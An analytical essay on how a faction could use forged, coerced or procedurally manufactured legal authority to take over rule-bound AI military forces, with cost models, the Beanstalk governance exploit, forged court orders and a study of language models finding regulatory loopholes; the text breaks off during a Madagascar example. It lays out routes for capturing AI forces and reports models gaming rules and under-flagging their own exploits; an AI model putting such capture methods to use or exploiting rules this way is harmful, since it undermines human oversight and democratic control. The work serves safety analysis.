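# How a faction could use forged or engineered legal authority to take control of rule-bound AI forces

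## AI forces, authority conditions and manufactured triggers

An AI force is a military or police unit in which AI systems, not people, carry out orders to use force. No state has one yet. Suppose a state builds one to guard its capital and designs it to obey anyone whose orders meet certain legal conditions. A group of ministers and generals then seizes the city and sends the force three documents. The first is a constitutional court ruling that the president has forfeited the office and that the speaker of parliament is now acting president. The second is a decree in which the acting president declares a state of emergency and puts the force under the defense minister. The third is the minister's order, with a correct digital signature, to close the parliament building and hold the members inside for their own protection. The force's software confirms that the ruling appears in the court's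 register, that the decree cites the right article and that the signature matches the minister's key, and the machines then close the building.

Those checks do not cover how the documents came about. The judges may have signed with soldiers in the room, and the group itself may have carried out the attack that the decree cites. The minister may be under arrest while someone else uses the key. A human captain with the same papers might obey too, but could also telephone a friend at the court or find reasons to wait until daylight.

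The garrison in this example is rule-bound, meaning it obeys an order when stated conditions hold, without judging the order's purpose. Each of these is called an authority condition, such as "the highest court has so ruled". The issuer is the person or body whose act satisfies the condition (here the court, the acting president and the minister), and the trigger is the particular document, declaration or event that satisfies it. All three documents are valid on paper, which means they meet the rule's formal requirements, whether or not they serve its purpose.

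A manufactured trigger is one that somebody produces to gain control of the force. The obvious method is forgery, but a faction can also pressure a real issuer, or misuse a real procedure without forging or threatening anything. Authentication checks that a message really comes from the sender it names, so it can catch a forged order but not one that a judge signed under threat.

Four kinds of trigger matter most: court rulings, emergency declarations, orders from a commander and successions to office. A ruling usually requires the votes of several judges. An emergency declaration may require only one president and a claim about the facts, and an order may require only a credential or a convincing voice. A succession requires a vacancy, which a faction can arrange. One trigger can also lead to another. In the example, the ruling installed the acting president, the president's decree empowered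 the minister, and the minister's order moved the machines. The bad ruling therefore made the later decree and order formally correct.

### Why anyone would want a rule-bound force

The alternatives look worse, at least at first. One is a force that obeys a particular person. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, notes that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer, and a workforce to keep the economy going. Machines loyal to one leader would end that dependence. According to the report, an army does not have to be fully automated for this to matter, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other forces failed to intervene.

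In one of their scenarios, such loyalty arises without anyone planning a coup. During a crisis with a rival power, officials rush to buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders. The natural fix is a clear rule about which authority takes priority.

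An AI force could instead judge whether an order deserves obedience. That would give machines influence over who governs, and nobody can yet inspect an AI system's reasoning well enough to be comfortable with that. A legislature can write down, publish and test fixed conditions in advance, and those conditions serve whichever party wins the next election. A machine that follows them also has no career or family that plotters could threaten.

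Authority conditions are vulnerable because someone has to write them and someone else can study them. Forethought expects that a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to find legal vulnerabilities in constitutional safeguards. Against a rule-bound force, the group would be searching for conditions that trigger the force to act.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should be loyal to their principals (the people they work for) only within the bounds of the law. The agents should refuse illegal actions even when a principal orders them. The article defines AI agents as AI systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. It would have them follow a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional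 and criminal law.

O'Keefe and colleagues want to prevent governments from being staffed by "AI henchmen", agents that serve without refusing to break the law. Such agents may follow unlawful orders, or choose unlawful means to a policy goal, much more readily than human officials would. Punishing someone afterwards is a weak remedy because immunity doctrines often shield officials and the state. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore focus on design. They want the law to require developers to build in the refusal, and to place legal duties directly on the agents.

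A law-following AI differs from a rule-bound force. Earlier legal scholars mostly assumed that engineers would translate a handful of legal rules into code before deployment. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI progress has made that assumption outdated. Current models already reason about statutes in ordinary language with some reliability, and a future agent could look up the applicable law, notice when it changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. Given the minister's order, their agent would check whether holding the members of parliament is legal, while the garrison in the example checks only whether the right papers exist.

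It is less clear how much this helps against a manufactured trigger, because whether an act is legal often depends on what a court or other authority has done. For example, holding a legislator without a warrant is kidnapping, but a warrant may make it an arrest. Even an agent that reads the law well will then have to look to the court, the decree or the line of succession, and it will need some way to tell a sound ruling from a coerced one. O'Keefe and colleagues call their article a first step that leaves many important questions unanswered, and this seems to be one of them.

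### What obedient machines take out of the chain of command

Officers in human armies keep a little independence from their commanders, which acts as a check that no rulebook spells out in full. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, gives the example of an order to take and hold an island. Officers at each level break it down into smaller orders, such as steering a ship to certain coordinates, preparing the landing craft or firing on a target. The general controls the force only because they do this faithfully. But an officer can also question an order that does not fit what the unit sees, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is manifestly unlawful, meaning so plainly illegal that the law expects a soldier to refuse it. Torges calls this independence a safety valve because it stops corruption at one level from passing automatically to every level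 below.

Replacing officers with perfectly loyal machines removes the possibility of human refusal one level at a time. The human wingman, who flies beside the lead pilot and could hesitate, goes first. Next, a lead drone takes an objective, such as suppressing a sector's air defenses, and divides it among a swarm by itself, which moves the human up one level. Torges sees nothing in principle to stop this before a single person sits above a fully autonomous network. Whoever captures the top post then controls the whole network, whether that is an outside hacker, a plotting insider or an AI system within the network pursuing its own aims. The risk rises well before that point, because it depends on how few posts control a decisive share of the force, and by default that number falls with each human removed from the chain.

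Competition makes the process hard to resist, in Torges's account, since a country whose rival automates may feel forced to match it.

The strength of this structural argument depends on how often officers use the independence they have. Torges describes the room for refusal as marginal and the circumstances for it as very narrow. If officers almost always obey an order with legal cover, automation removes less of a safeguard than the argument suggests. Only the record of past coups and emergencies can settle how often they obey.

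A rule-bound force restores one check, because its machines refuse orders that lack the required authority. Torges allows for these refusals, on narrow grounds such as legality, within one of three safeguards that the article borrows from nuclear command. But every machine applies the same check to the same document, so they all accept a doubtful decree or all reject it, whereas some of a thousand human officers would refuse it and might delay the rest. The single point of failure therefore moves from the commander to the authority condition and whoever can satisfy it.

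### How far automation has gone by late 2026

The clearest movement is in the air. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are drones that fly as "loyal wingmen", with one crewed aircraft directing a handful of them. In June 2026 the Air Force gave Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build the first of them, and six other firms are competing to write the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). A General Atomics drone, the YFQ-42A, has since fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert, after a similar live-fire event with Anduril in July (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*). The test shows that the aircraft can shoot, but not how much of the decision a pilot would keep in combat.

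The planned numbers are large enough to matter for Torges's argument. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force now wants at least 500 of these drones by 2032, and another 500 new drones to succeed its older MQ-9s.

Military headquarters also use automation, which informs human decisions but does not yet replace the people who make them. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Records that The Intercept sued to obtain show that prototypes from those contracts became the basis of AI tools now running on the department's classified networks (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). In Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart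 System platform. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, take the operation as proof that AI is now central to American warfighting.

The existing limits on AI forces are mostly soft. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is vague, and the department can rewrite its own directive. For reasons like these, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions by statute. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) adds the practical worry that autonomy is most useful where communications fail, which is also where no human can step in. The United States and China went further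 on nuclear weapons in 2024, jointly stating that AI should not have authority to launch them. Keating (2026) cites that statement in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* but doubts that a human in the loop is as much protection as people assume.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The closest thing to a public debate about what military AI should obey began as a dispute over contract terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the later appeals opinion, recounts the events. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the defense secretary), ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24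 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused on February 26, and on March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Other AI developers had accepted the "any lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The Pentagon's case is partly about who commands and partly about reliability. In a February statement, which Anthropic (2026) reproduced in its petition to the appeals court, the Pentagon demanded access for every lawful purpose and accused the company of seeking "veto power". It also argued that a supplier could build in restrictions that the military cannot monitor, limiting even lawful uses, and pointed to tasks that Claude had already refused, as Courthouse News reported from the oral argument in May.

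Anthropic answered that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also argued that it cannot control its models once the military deploys them in classified settings. If that is true, there is less reason to fear that a company will switch off a weapon in mid-operation, but restrictions already built into the model remain a concern.

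The courts have split. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down a parallel designation under a different law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats that distinction as central to the ruling. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation before it by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the argument, dissented.

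On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), writing on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In September the military was already poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

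Anthropic's petition challenged its exclusion as a supplier but did not raise the central question for a rule-bound force, which is who decides whether a use is lawful. An any-lawful-use clause sets an authority condition but names no issuer. Day to day, the department's own lawyers would decide what is lawful, and judges would rule later, if at all. If a faction obtained a decree that made holding members of parliament lawful on paper, the clause would permit it. Anthropic's two prohibitions are content limits, which ban certain actions whoever orders them, so a new ruling or decree does not remove them. However, a ban on autonomous weapons needs a definition, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that no one can agree on one. The Pentagon's complaint about a private veto also applies, because a company that can stop an army from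 acting is one more body that a faction could put under pressure.

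## How a fixed obedience rule can be satisfied from outside

An AI force might need approval from a supplier with a veto, or more usually from a court, legislature or president. A faction can try to influence any of them, and some are much easier to influence than others, so the force's vulnerability depends on how its obedience rule combines their approvals.

A fixed obedience rule is in effect a logical formula made up of authority conditions, each true or false at a given moment, joined by AND and OR. The force obeys when the formula is true. A faction can therefore gain the force's obedience by making enough of the conditions true, which it can do through a court or a president's office without breaking into the machines.

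Each condition has a capture cost, which measures how hard it is for a faction to manufacture the trigger, and a blocking cost, which measures how hard it is for the faction to keep the condition from being met. Both combine money, time, the risk of prison and the number of people the faction has to trust. Using a single number for all of these is crude, but it is enough to show how the form of a rule changes the two costs.

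The method comes from computer security. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts an attacker's goal at the top of a diagram and the ways of reaching it underneath. To open a safe, a thief can pick the lock, cut the door or learn the combination. Any one of these is enough, which makes this an OR, so opening the safe costs as much as the cheapest option. Learning the combination by eavesdropping is an AND, because the thief must both listen in and get the owner to say the numbers aloud, so its cost is the sum of the two steps. The calculation is reversed for a faction that wants to stop the force from obeying, because it must block every condition in an OR rule but only one in an AND rule.

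### The price of three simple rules

The figures below are illustrative. They show the arithmetic and estimate nothing about any real country. Suppose three issuers can authorize the force to act, at these costs to a faction:

| Issuer | Cost to capture | Cost to block |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | 3 | 9 |
| Legislature | 8 | 4 |
| Court | 10 | 2 |

The executive is easy to capture because one signature is enough, but hard to block because a deputy can sign instead. Winning over a majority of the court's judges is hard, but a faction can stop the court from ruling by keeping a few of them away.

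Whoever writes the obedience rule could let any one issuer activate the force, require any two, or insist on all three:

| The force obeys if | Cost to capture | Cost to block | Cost to capture if the legislature controls the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| any one issuer approves (OR) | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| any two of the three approve | 11 | 6 | 8 |
| all three approve (AND) | 21 | 2 | 11 |

Under the OR rule, the faction needs 3 units of resources to capture the executive and can ignore the other issuers. Blocking that rule takes 15 units, because the faction has to silence all three issuers (9 + 4 + 2). The AND rule raises the resources needed for capture to 21 units but lowers those needed for blocking to 2, since stalling the court is enough. The two-of-three rule takes 11 units to capture, through the executive and the legislature, and 6 to block, through the legislature and the court.

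Blocking AI forces from acting is probably the milder danger while human units can step in. But a faction with a few loyal battalions of its own may only want an AI garrison to stay in its barracks while the faction seizes power.

The pattern holds for any number of issuers. If a rule requires *k* approvals out of *n*, capturing it takes the combined effort of capturing the *k* issuers that are easiest to capture, and blocking it takes the combined effort of blocking the *n* − *k* + 1 issuers that are easiest to block. Raising *k* makes the rule harder to capture but easier to block, so the drafters have to decide which failure they fear more or make the individual issuers harder to capture and block.

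These sums assume that the faction needs separate effort for each issuer. If the legislature controls the court, for instance because it can replace the judges, as some real legislatures have done, the faction gets both for 8. The AND rule then falls from 21 to 11 and the two-of-three rule from 11 to 8, although both rules still name three separate bodies. The garrison in the opening example had this weakness. Its three checks look like an AND rule, but once the group had the ruling, getting the other two documents took very little extra effort.

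The cost also depends on the attacker. Schneier recommends pairing each diagram with what is known about the attackers, since they differ in skill, money, access and willingness to take risks. A sitting president who wants to stay in office past the end of the term already controls the executive, so satisfying the OR rule costs 0, the two-of-three rule 8 and the AND rule 18. If the president's party also runs the legislature, and the legislature controls the court, satisfying any of the three rules costs 0.

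Protecting individual issuers has limited value because the faction can switch targets. In one of Schneier's examples, the cheapest way into a safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person more raises the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because threats are then cheaper than bribery. Likewise, if the state raises the cost of capturing the executive from 3 to 12, the cost of satisfying the OR rule rises only to 8, because the faction can capture the legislature instead. Extra protection for the court, the most expensive issuer to capture, doesn't raise the cost under either the OR rule or the two-of-three rule.

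An attacker can capture an issuer by forging its act, pressuring it, or misusing a real procedure, so the issuer is only as secure as the easiest of these methods allows. When people argued over the length of the keys in PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail, Schneier pointed out that an attacker would find it much easier to record the victim's keystrokes. A military that only strengthens the signatures on its orders may be making the same mistake, since threatening the signer is as easy as before.

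The model omits two effects that work in opposite directions. Each additional issuer adds people who might talk, so a rule with many issuers is probably safer from capture than the model's sum suggests. But a rule can become much easier to satisfy in a crisis, when a frightened legislature will approve in an hour what it would otherwise have debated for a month. The model also treats every condition as clearly met or unmet, but whether it is that clear depends on its wording.

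### Why the wording covers more than the purpose

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes legal rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, whereas a standard gets its content afterwards, when somebody applies it to what a person did. A speed limit is a rule, and an instruction to drive safely is a standard. Similarly, "obey when the highest court has so ruled" is a rule, and "obey the legitimate government" is a standard.

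In Kaplow's analysis, rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret and apply. This favors rules for an army's routine operations, because the drafters do their work once and thousands of machines can then apply the result easily. The argument for rules is weaker for coups, which are rare and never alike, so the drafters would have to write detailed provisions for situations they can hardly picture.

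Kaplow also argues that when people can easily find out how a rule applies to them, their conduct is more likely to reflect it. This is normally an advantage of rules, but here it also helps the faction, which can establish before it acts exactly which documents the machines will accept. Under a standard, it would have to guess how a particular colonel would judge the situation.

Better drafting can narrow the gap between a rule's wording and its purpose but cannot close it. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as an entrenched generalization, meaning that people follow it even where it gives the wrong answer for its own purpose. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because, read literally, it lets in a bear. Waiters who admit the guide dog because it does no harm are, in Schauer's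 terms, treating the sign as a rule of thumb. Even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly when lawmakers adopt it can still misfire in circumstances that nobody imagined.

The condition "the highest court has so ruled" is a proxy for something like "independent judges considered the law and reached this view". It is over-inclusive because it also covers a ruling that judges signed at gunpoint, which a faction exploits when it manufactures a ruling. It is under-inclusive because it leaves out judges who escaped the capital and all agree by telephone that the decree is void, which a faction exploits when it blocks a ruling. Adding detail, such as a quorum, an open session or a waiting period, reduces both problems. But Kaplow treats the amount of detail as separate from whether lawmakers settle a law's content in advance, and the faction can still read a detailed rule before it acts.

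Schauer knows all this and still defends rules, at least for some decision-makers. Officials who may set a rule aside when it seems unjust or silly will sometimes be wrong about that. A police officer might believe, perhaps correctly, that an illegal wiretap would do more good than harm in a particular case. Schauer would still be reluctant to let the officer decide, because that would give the officer the power to revise the rule. If following a rule produces six mistakes in a thousand cases and free judgment produces ten, the rule is better, even though each of the six looks foolish on its own. Where nobody has to follow rules, authority shifts to whoever makes the last decision, which in an AI force would be the machine.

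This is a good argument, and I think most of the case for rule-bound forces rests on it.

Schauer's argument for fixed rules weighs errors by their frequency multiplied by their harm, but it treats them as random. A faction can look for a situation in which the rule gives the wrong answer and arrange it. This makes errors more frequent, and the loss of a capital is about as much harm as one error can do. The argument is therefore weaker for obedience rules than for wiretaps. Free judgment is also vulnerable, since a faction can try to persuade whoever exercises it. Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to craft justifications that win military AI systems over to a coup.

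Schauer also describes a middle course, which he believes American judges mostly follow. They treat a rule as a strong presumption and depart from it only for a reason of great strength. They take a quick look for such a reason in each case, without reopening the whole question, and act only on an obvious one. A human captain who accepts most paperwork but balks at a decree delivered by men with guns is doing roughly this. Designers could try to build the same habit into an AI force, but "a reason of great strength" is itself a standard, and somebody has to decide what meets it.

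In Schauer's account, refusing to apply a rule where it reaches too far seems to claim less power than extending it to cases it omits. By that reasoning, in doubtful cases, a garrison that declines an order with correct papers oversteps less than one that acts without any papers. Schauer cautions that this depends on which kind of official error one fears more. If the garrison is the only force in the city, refusing an order can decide who governs just as obeying it can.

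### Three ways to read an unclear condition

Authority conditions also tend to become unclear in the situations they exist for. If half the judges of the highest court moved to another city and issued their own ruling, a rule to obey "the highest court" would not settle which ruling to follow. Forethought asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis in which authorities disagree about what is legal. It considers training the system to follow the intent of the rule's author, the verdict of a committee or court, or the system's own reasonable reading of the text, and it finds a danger in each.

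Following the author's intent works well when a rule's wording covers a case by accident. A guide dog gets into a restaurant that bans dogs, because the owner plainly never meant to exclude it. Forethought objects that authors may have intentions that no other reader could find in the text, and that a powerful system acting on them would give the authors a private way to control it. In a military, the authors might be a few ministry lawyers or the engineers who write the system's training documents. If the author is a legislature, its several hundred members rarely share one intention.

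An AI system could defer to a committee or court by predicting how that body would rule and acting accordingly, which is closer to how law already works. But Forethought points out that full deference would allow the committee itself to stage a coup. Courts do not have that power today because people would stop deferring to a sufficiently unreasonable judgment, a limit that would not apply to machines trained to defer. A human military, for example, would be unlikely to back a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the legislature and the executive.

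In the cost model, an interpreter of this kind works like an extra issuer joined to the rule by OR, because whoever controls the interpretation can declare every other condition met. If the court in the worked example has the last word on what counts as an act of the legislature or the executive, the cost of capturing the AND rule falls from 21 to 10, and the cost of capturing the two-of-three rule falls from 11 to 10.

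Forethought finds one variant more promising, in which the system predicts what the committee would say if its members were in their right minds and acting in good faith. That would deal with the ruling signed at gunpoint, but Forethought concedes that this variant is less well defined. The machine would also be setting aside the judges' actual ruling and acting on one it had only predicted. Citizens would have to trust the machine to determine which judges were acting freely, which comes close to letting it decide who governs.

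If an AI system relies only on the text of the law, no person or committee gets special control, but the system may act on a loophole that someone finds and nobody anticipated. Developers could train it to reject such readings as unreasonable, though Forethought expects those judgments to get difficult quickly.

Forethought does not choose among the three. It most strongly recommends spending a very large amount of effort and computing power on finding edge cases in advance, including absurd ones, and testing both the rules and the systems against them.

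### Beanstalk: a rule that software applied as written

Most software applies its rules exactly as written, and on April 17, 2022 that cost the users of Beanstalk about $182 million. Beanstalk was a project on the Ethereum blockchain that issued a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to hold a steady price. Its governing rules were computer code, which gave depositors votes in proportion to their deposits and carried out whatever proposals they passed. According to the security firm Halborn, an emergency procedure allowed a proposal with a two-thirds majority to take effect after 24 hours, without going through the standard process.

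The attacker first deposited some of Beanstalk's currency to gain the right to make proposals, then filed one to transfer the project's assets to themselves. After the 24 hours had passed, the attacker took out flash loans, which are borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* lists about $350 million borrowed in one currency, and Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* puts the total at over a billion dollars. Depositing the borrowed money in Beanstalk gave the attacker enough votes for a two-thirds majority. The attacker then used the emergency procedure to carry out the transfer, repaid the loans, and kept about $76 million.

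Nobody forged a vote or broke the code, so better authentication would not have helped. The two-thirds condition was presumably there to show that most of the owners wanted a change, and owners have good reason not to loot their own project. But as Veridise explains, the code measured voting power at the instant of the decision, when it could have used a fixed earlier date, so the attacker only had to borrow a majority for one transaction. In the terms of the cost model, the designers had assumed that meeting the condition would cost as much as buying two-thirds of the votes, but its real capture cost was the price of borrowing them.

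The waiting period failed for a related reason. A delay protects people only if the threat is visible during it. Other owners had a day to notice a hostile proposal, but the majority behind it did not exist until that day was over. *DAO governance attacks, and how to avoid them*, published by the venture capital firm a16z crypto, notes that the takeover happened within a single block, the unit in which a blockchain records transactions, so it was over before anyone could react.

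The security firm Omniscia had audited Beanstalk's code, but it later reported that the code in use differed from the code it had examined. The developers disputed its account, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*. Whoever was right, an AI force could face this risk, since its obedience rule might change after experts have approved it.

The comparison with a state has limits, because capturing a supreme court takes much longer than a few seconds and leaves witnesses. A16z crypto describes a slower attack that is a closer match. The attacker opens many anonymous accounts, gradually accumulates votes and behaves like any other holder, which works because few members of such organizations vote. But a rule-bound force is like Beanstalk in that there is no one between the trigger and the action who could find a majority suspicious and delay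 the action.

### How well AI finds the gaps

A faction with a good lawyer can look for gaps in the rules. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a language model would find such gaps without being asked. They took 32 real regulations whose loopholes the authorities had later closed, on subjects such as drug patents and airline tickets, and simulated each one as it stood before the amendments. They added 20 invented regulations with planted loopholes, and a second version of those 20 rewritten as the laws of fictional worlds. They call the set of 72 simulations SocioHack.

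The researchers then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that work. In each round the model received the text of a regulation and how the simulation would score the outcome, and wrote plans in ordinary language. A separate model, Gemini-3-flash, worked out each plan's consequences and scored them. Plans that broke the rules earned no reward. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system wrote a patch to close it and added the patch to the rules for the next round.

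The trained model recovered 61.25% of the historically patched loopholes, and 90.85% of the strategies it produced matched a real one. In the airline simulation, which rewarded cheap travel, one plan used "hidden city" tickets, where the passenger books a longer trip because it is cheaper and gets off at the stopover. The plan included carrying only hand luggage, since checked bags go on to the final destination, and keeping frequent flyer accounts off these bookings. It touched on nine of the ten changes that airlines had made to stop the practice.

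Reinforcement learning explains only part of the result. The same model without the extra training, given an equal number of attempts in one batch, recovered 53.75%. The training gave no clear advantage on the invented regulations, and in the fictional worlds the untrained model did better, with 60.6% against the trained model's 52.1%. If anything, this makes the result more worrying, because a faction may need only an ordinary model and many attempts.

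The model had probably read about some of the historical loopholes, which are public knowledge, so memory could explain some of its success. It could not have read about the fictional laws, and it still found about half of their loopholes. But the researchers had planted those loopholes and made sure they could be found.

Liu and colleagues extended the training from 10 rounds to 100 on five of the historical regulations. Scores peaked early, but new loopholes kept accumulating to the end despite the patches. Many later plans used the same trick as before in language that satisfied the latest patch, because the patches had dealt with the wording of an exploit but not its mechanism. The early peak is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the most profitable gaps are found first. It is less reassuring for an obedience rule, because a tax loophole that saves little money is a small problem,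 but a faction needs only one set of papers that the machines accept, however awkward they were to obtain.

Common safeguards did little. The models often refused when asked outright for loopholes, but almost never when the task was to get a high score. When the trained model reviewed its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. It was worst at spotting those that relied on procedural ambiguity or on how institutions interact, as a manufactured trigger often would. This is one reason to doubt that an AI force could protect itself by asking a copy of its own model whether an order abuses the rules.

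SocioHack is a simulation, and one AI model judged whether each strategy matched a real loophole. That model agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. Liu and colleagues did not test closed frontier models or defenses such as formal verification and human expert review. None of their regulations covered who commands troops. A gap in a constitution is harder to use than a gap in an airline's terms, because the faction still has to get real judges or ministers to act on it.

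Liu and colleagues suggest using the same search defensively, by running it on a new rule before it takes effect, much as Forethought recommends. That would probably find many of the gaps. But the drafters have to find nearly all of them using the models available when they write the rule, while a faction can keep searching with newer models for as long as the rule stays fixed.

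## Court rulings that are forged, packed or coerced

A ruling from the highest court is probably the most useful single document a faction could obtain for controlling a rule-bound force. In a crisis, legislators, ministers and generals argue about who has authority, and many constitutions leave a court to decide. Whoever writes the force's obedience rule will be tempted to rely on the court too, most simply with a rule such as "obey a ruling of the competent court". Software can apply that rule by finding the ruling in the court's register and confirming that the court handles that kind of case. This check works well against forgery, the crudest method, but less well against subtler methods such as packing or coercing the court.

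### Forged orders

In 2016 Google received a forged judgment, purportedly from a court in Miami-Dade County, Florida, declaring a reporter's article about a company called MergeworthRX libelous. Google hid the article from its search results, as it often does when it receives such an order, although the law does not strictly require this. The case number on the judgment belonged to an unrelated case, and the company had never sued the reporter.

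Volokh (2021), in *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)*, a law professor's study of such schemes, examined orders that people had sent to Google and other platforms, mostly between 2012 and October 2016. A post on Volokh's legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*, reprints the introduction with the counts. Besides about 700 American libel orders that looked legitimate, Volokh found more than 200 that were forged, fraudulent or at least highly suspicious:

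| What was wrong with the order | Number found | Would court records show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody forged it | over 90 | No |
| The defendant apparently did not exist | over 30 | Yes |
| The defendant falsely claimed to have written the page | over 30 | Yes |
| It covered official documents or news articles that the defendant had not written | about 10 | Yes |
| The plaintiff made no real attempt to find the defendant | about 60 | Yes |

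Many of the forgeries were careless. Lumen (2017), an archive of takedown requests whose data Volokh used, lists some signs of forgery: a notary with the ID number 12345678, a judge whose title did not exist in that jurisdiction, and real case numbers taken from other cases. One order was meant to hide an article about an earlier forgery. Volokh checked with the court, which had not issued the order, according to Techdirt's *Aspiring actor forges court order to delist content* (2017). The man who had sent it to Google said it was only a proposed order. Someone even tried to hide a story in The Times of London with a document that purported to come from the UK Supreme Court, according to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy.

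Google seems to check most orders against court records, and Volokh thinks it ignored most of the forgeries. An AI force could do better, since it would receive far fewer rulings and could look up every one, so forgery is a poor way to obtain a ruling except in two cases. The first is a sealed ruling, because the court will tell an outsider at most that the file is sealed. Volokh wants courts that rely on sealed orders to confirm whether a given copy matches the one on file. A military would need the same service, because judges might well seal a ruling about troops. The second is a false entry in the court's register, which a faction's soldiers may be able to make if they hold the court building. The AI force would then find that the forged ruling matched the record.

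### Real orders obtained by deceit

Courts did issue the other suspicious orders, about 130 in all. Some companies that sell "reputation management" apparently invented a defendant, then sent the court both the complaint and an answer in which the defendant admitted everything. The court accepted the agreement and closed the case. In other cases a real person signed a false statement, sometimes before a notary, claiming to have written the offending page. Lumen reported that the Texas attorney general sued one company, Solvera Group, alleging a scheme of this kind. Volokh considers the evidence for some of these categories less clear than for the forgeries. But if the classification is roughly right, someone who checked only that an order appeared in court records would have accepted more than half of the bad ones.

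A faction could adapt the method by filing a constitutional petition against an official who secretly supports the faction and concedes every point. This would be harder in a supreme court than in a county court, because several judges hear the case, the press follows it, and real opponents ask to be heard. These safeguards would be weaker if the court held the hearing overnight with half the parties in hiding. Volokh's cases were small libel suits that nobody contested, so the numbers are weak evidence of how often a faction could fool a highest court.

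Volokh also found people using real orders to do more than the court had decided. Some won an order against a person who had commented beneath a news article, then sent it to Google to get the whole article hidden. Others included government documents or newspaper stories in a long list of web pages that the defendant had supposedly written. The military equivalent of the first trick would be to use a warrant for one minister's arrest to occupy the ministry. An AI force can catch that by comparing the requested action with the text of the ruling. That check would miss the second trick, because the extra item is in the text that the judge signed.

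Google can refuse an order that looks wrong. In *Hassell v. Bird*, the California Supreme Court held that courts may not impose such injunctions on search engines and hosting companies that were not parties to the case. Volokh agrees, arguing that these companies are the first line of defense against fraud as long as they have no duty to comply. They can ask for more documents and turn down a request if the answers do not satisfy them. When Volokh was writing, Congress was considering a bill to remove platforms' immunity from libel claims if they ignored a court order, which would have pressured them to stop asking. A rule-bound force that must obey any registered ruling would have even less freedom to question a suspicious one.

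In Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices*, Adam Holland, who managed the Lumen project, gives three options for a recipient that can no longer presume court orders are valid. It can stop honoring them, spend much more on tracing each one, or accept more mistakes in both directions. A military would presumably trace them, but tracing would not reveal whether the judges ruled freely.

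### Madagascar: a ruling on the day of the takeover

On October 14, 2025, an army colonel took power in Madagascar, and the country's highest court made him head of state the same day. Protests led by young people had begun on September 25 over power cuts and water shortages, and security forces had killed some of the demonstrators. On October 11, CAPSAT, an elite army unit, sided with the protesters. President Andry Rajoelina left the country on October 12, reportedly on a French military aircraft, without resigning. He then issued a decree dissolving the National Assembly, but the deputies met anyway on October 14 and removed him with 130 votes, more than the required two-thirds.

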